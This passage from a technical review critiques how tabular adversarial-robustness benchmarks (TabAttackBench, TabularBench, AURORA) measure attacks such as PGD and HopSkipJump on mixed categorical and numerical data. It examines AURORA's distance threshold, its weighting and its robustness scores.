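As measured by sparsity, FGSM and BIM changed at most 1% of the one-hot categorical columns and most of the numerical columns when attacking the three neural networks. PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns on every model. TabAttackBench suggests that PGD can move through the discrete space of categories.

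The random start is a simpler explanation. It shifts every column up or down, and about half of those shifts would take a 0/1 column below 0 or above 1. If the program clips these values back to 0 or 1, about half the columns remain changed, as He and colleagues found. This explanation is also consistent with the logistic regression results, where all three l-infinity attacks changed 40% to 52% of the one-hot columns.

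However, an attack can change a categorical column without switching the category. He et al. used a standard budget of 0.3 for this comparison, so PGD cannot have moved anyone in Adult from one occupation to another. It can only have produced records with fractional values for several occupations.

Some of the distances are larger than the stated budget allows. Adult has 105 columns, so a budget of 0.3 limits the Euclidean distance to 0.3 × √105, or 3.07, but PGD's distance for the ordinary neural network was 4.42. On phoneme, which has five columns, the limit is 0.67, but one of PGD's distances was 1.27. The experiments may have used a larger budget or a different scale in these cases, so the distances are a poor basis for comparing attacks.

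### AURORA's threshold

Silva and colleagues demonstrate AURORA on a network intrusion detector. They reduced the data to two numeric features (the number of bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (the protocol and the connection state). Four features would be far too few for Cascioli and colleagues' speed test, but AURORA has no minimum.

The tool adds the Euclidean distance between the scaled numerical features to the number of one-hot columns that differ. A valid switch of category changes two columns, so it adds 2. For C categorical features, the largest distance that escapes a reduction in weight is

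T = 2C + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

A record at distance d then has the weight

- 1, if d is at most T
- 1 − 0.9(d − T)/T, if d is between T and 2T
- T / (20(d − 1.5T)), if d is above 2T

In the intrusion data, C is 2 and the medians add about 0.03, so T is 4.03.

| Change to the record | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| New protocol | 2 | 1 |
| New protocol and new connection state | 4 | 1 |
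| Distance of 1.5T | 6.05 | 0.55 |
| Distance of 2T | 8.06 | 0.10 |
| Typical result of an unconstrained attack | 147.22 | 0.0014 |

An attack can therefore replace every category and still receive full weight. This seems to have happened in the experiment with one constrained attack, HopSkipJump. Its typical distance was 4.0, just under the threshold of 4.05, which implies that it usually changed both the protocol and the state, and its success rate of 42.9% counted in full.

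The allowance also grows with the number of categorical features. For Adult, which has eight, T would be at least 16. An altered record could differ in all eight, including occupation, marital status, race and country of birth, and still have full weight. In the intrusion data, if the numerical features run from 0 to 1, no two valid records can be more than 5.41 apart, so no valid record can have a weight below 0.69. The threshold hardly limits valid changes and mainly affects records with values far outside the normal range.

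AURORA also leaves some invalid records unpenalized. As Silva and colleagues describe the procedure, it adds a penalty for an invalid category only if the distance is already above T. Changing a connection state from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0) alters two columns, so the distance is 2, which is not above T, and the impossible state keeps its full weight.

### Values of 247,739 in a 0/1 column

Without constraints, HopSkipJump produced values of up to 247,739 in the one-hot columns for connection state, where only 0 and 1 are possible. It changed the detector's prediction for 81.8% of the records. AURORA reduced that figure to 0.12%.

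The reported figures are consistent with a single weight for each attack, based on its median distance, since 81.8% × 0.0014 is about 0.12%. This can give odd results. Suppose an attack fools a model on 500 records. If 300 of the altered records are valid and 200 are absurd, the median distance is small and all 500 count in full. If only 200 are valid, the median is enormous and the valid ones get almost no weight. Weighting each record separately would avoid this.

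AURORA also combines the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the weighted success rate of targeted attacks, the weighted share of changed predictions, and the unweighted relative loss of accuracy. The standard score averages over all attacks, and the worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each percentage.

| Attacks on the same detector | Standard score | Worst-case score |
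|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained | 83 | 73 |

The detector looks "very robust" under unsuitable attacks but "not robust" in the worst case under suitable ones. Silva and colleagues warn against reading the unconstrained scores as a measure of the model. The standard score is also weak because its average includes an attack that never changed a prediction. Adding more ineffective attacks would raise the score further.

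### Excluding, constraining or down-weighting

HopSkipJump's success rate against this detector was 81.8% with every record counted, 42.9% with constraints and 0.12% after weighting. Only the 42.9% figure is based on records with valid categories, and even those records may break rules that Silva and colleagues did not write down. For example, a record may combine a protocol and a state that never occur together in real network traffic.

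Constraining the attack makes each success meaningful, because the altered record satisfies every known rule. But someone has to write the rules, which is partly why TabularBench has only five datasets. Constraints also make the search harder, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, as the results on CTU show. An evaluator can check for missed adversarial examples by running the search ten times as long on a sample of records.

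Down-weighting takes much less preparation, because it requires only a list of which columns belong to which category. It also lets users see when an attack failed by producing nonsense. But the resulting percentage no longer corresponds to a count, so a rate of 0.12% could mean that almost no attack can fool the model or that the attack almost never produced a plausible record. Reporting the numbers of valid and invalid successes separately would remove this ambiguity and make weights unnecessary.

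Excluding a dataset avoids a misleading score and keeps the remaining scores comparable, but it also removes evidence that a different test could have supplied. TabularBench's smallest table has 28 features, so a hospital whose model uses eight columns will find no table of similar size there. TabAttackBench includes tables that small, but its success rates on mixed data count adversarial examples with fractional values in categorical features. If Silva and colleagues had excluded their four-column table because it was small and half categorical, they would not have found that a constrained attack designed for tables changes 89% of the detector's predictions.
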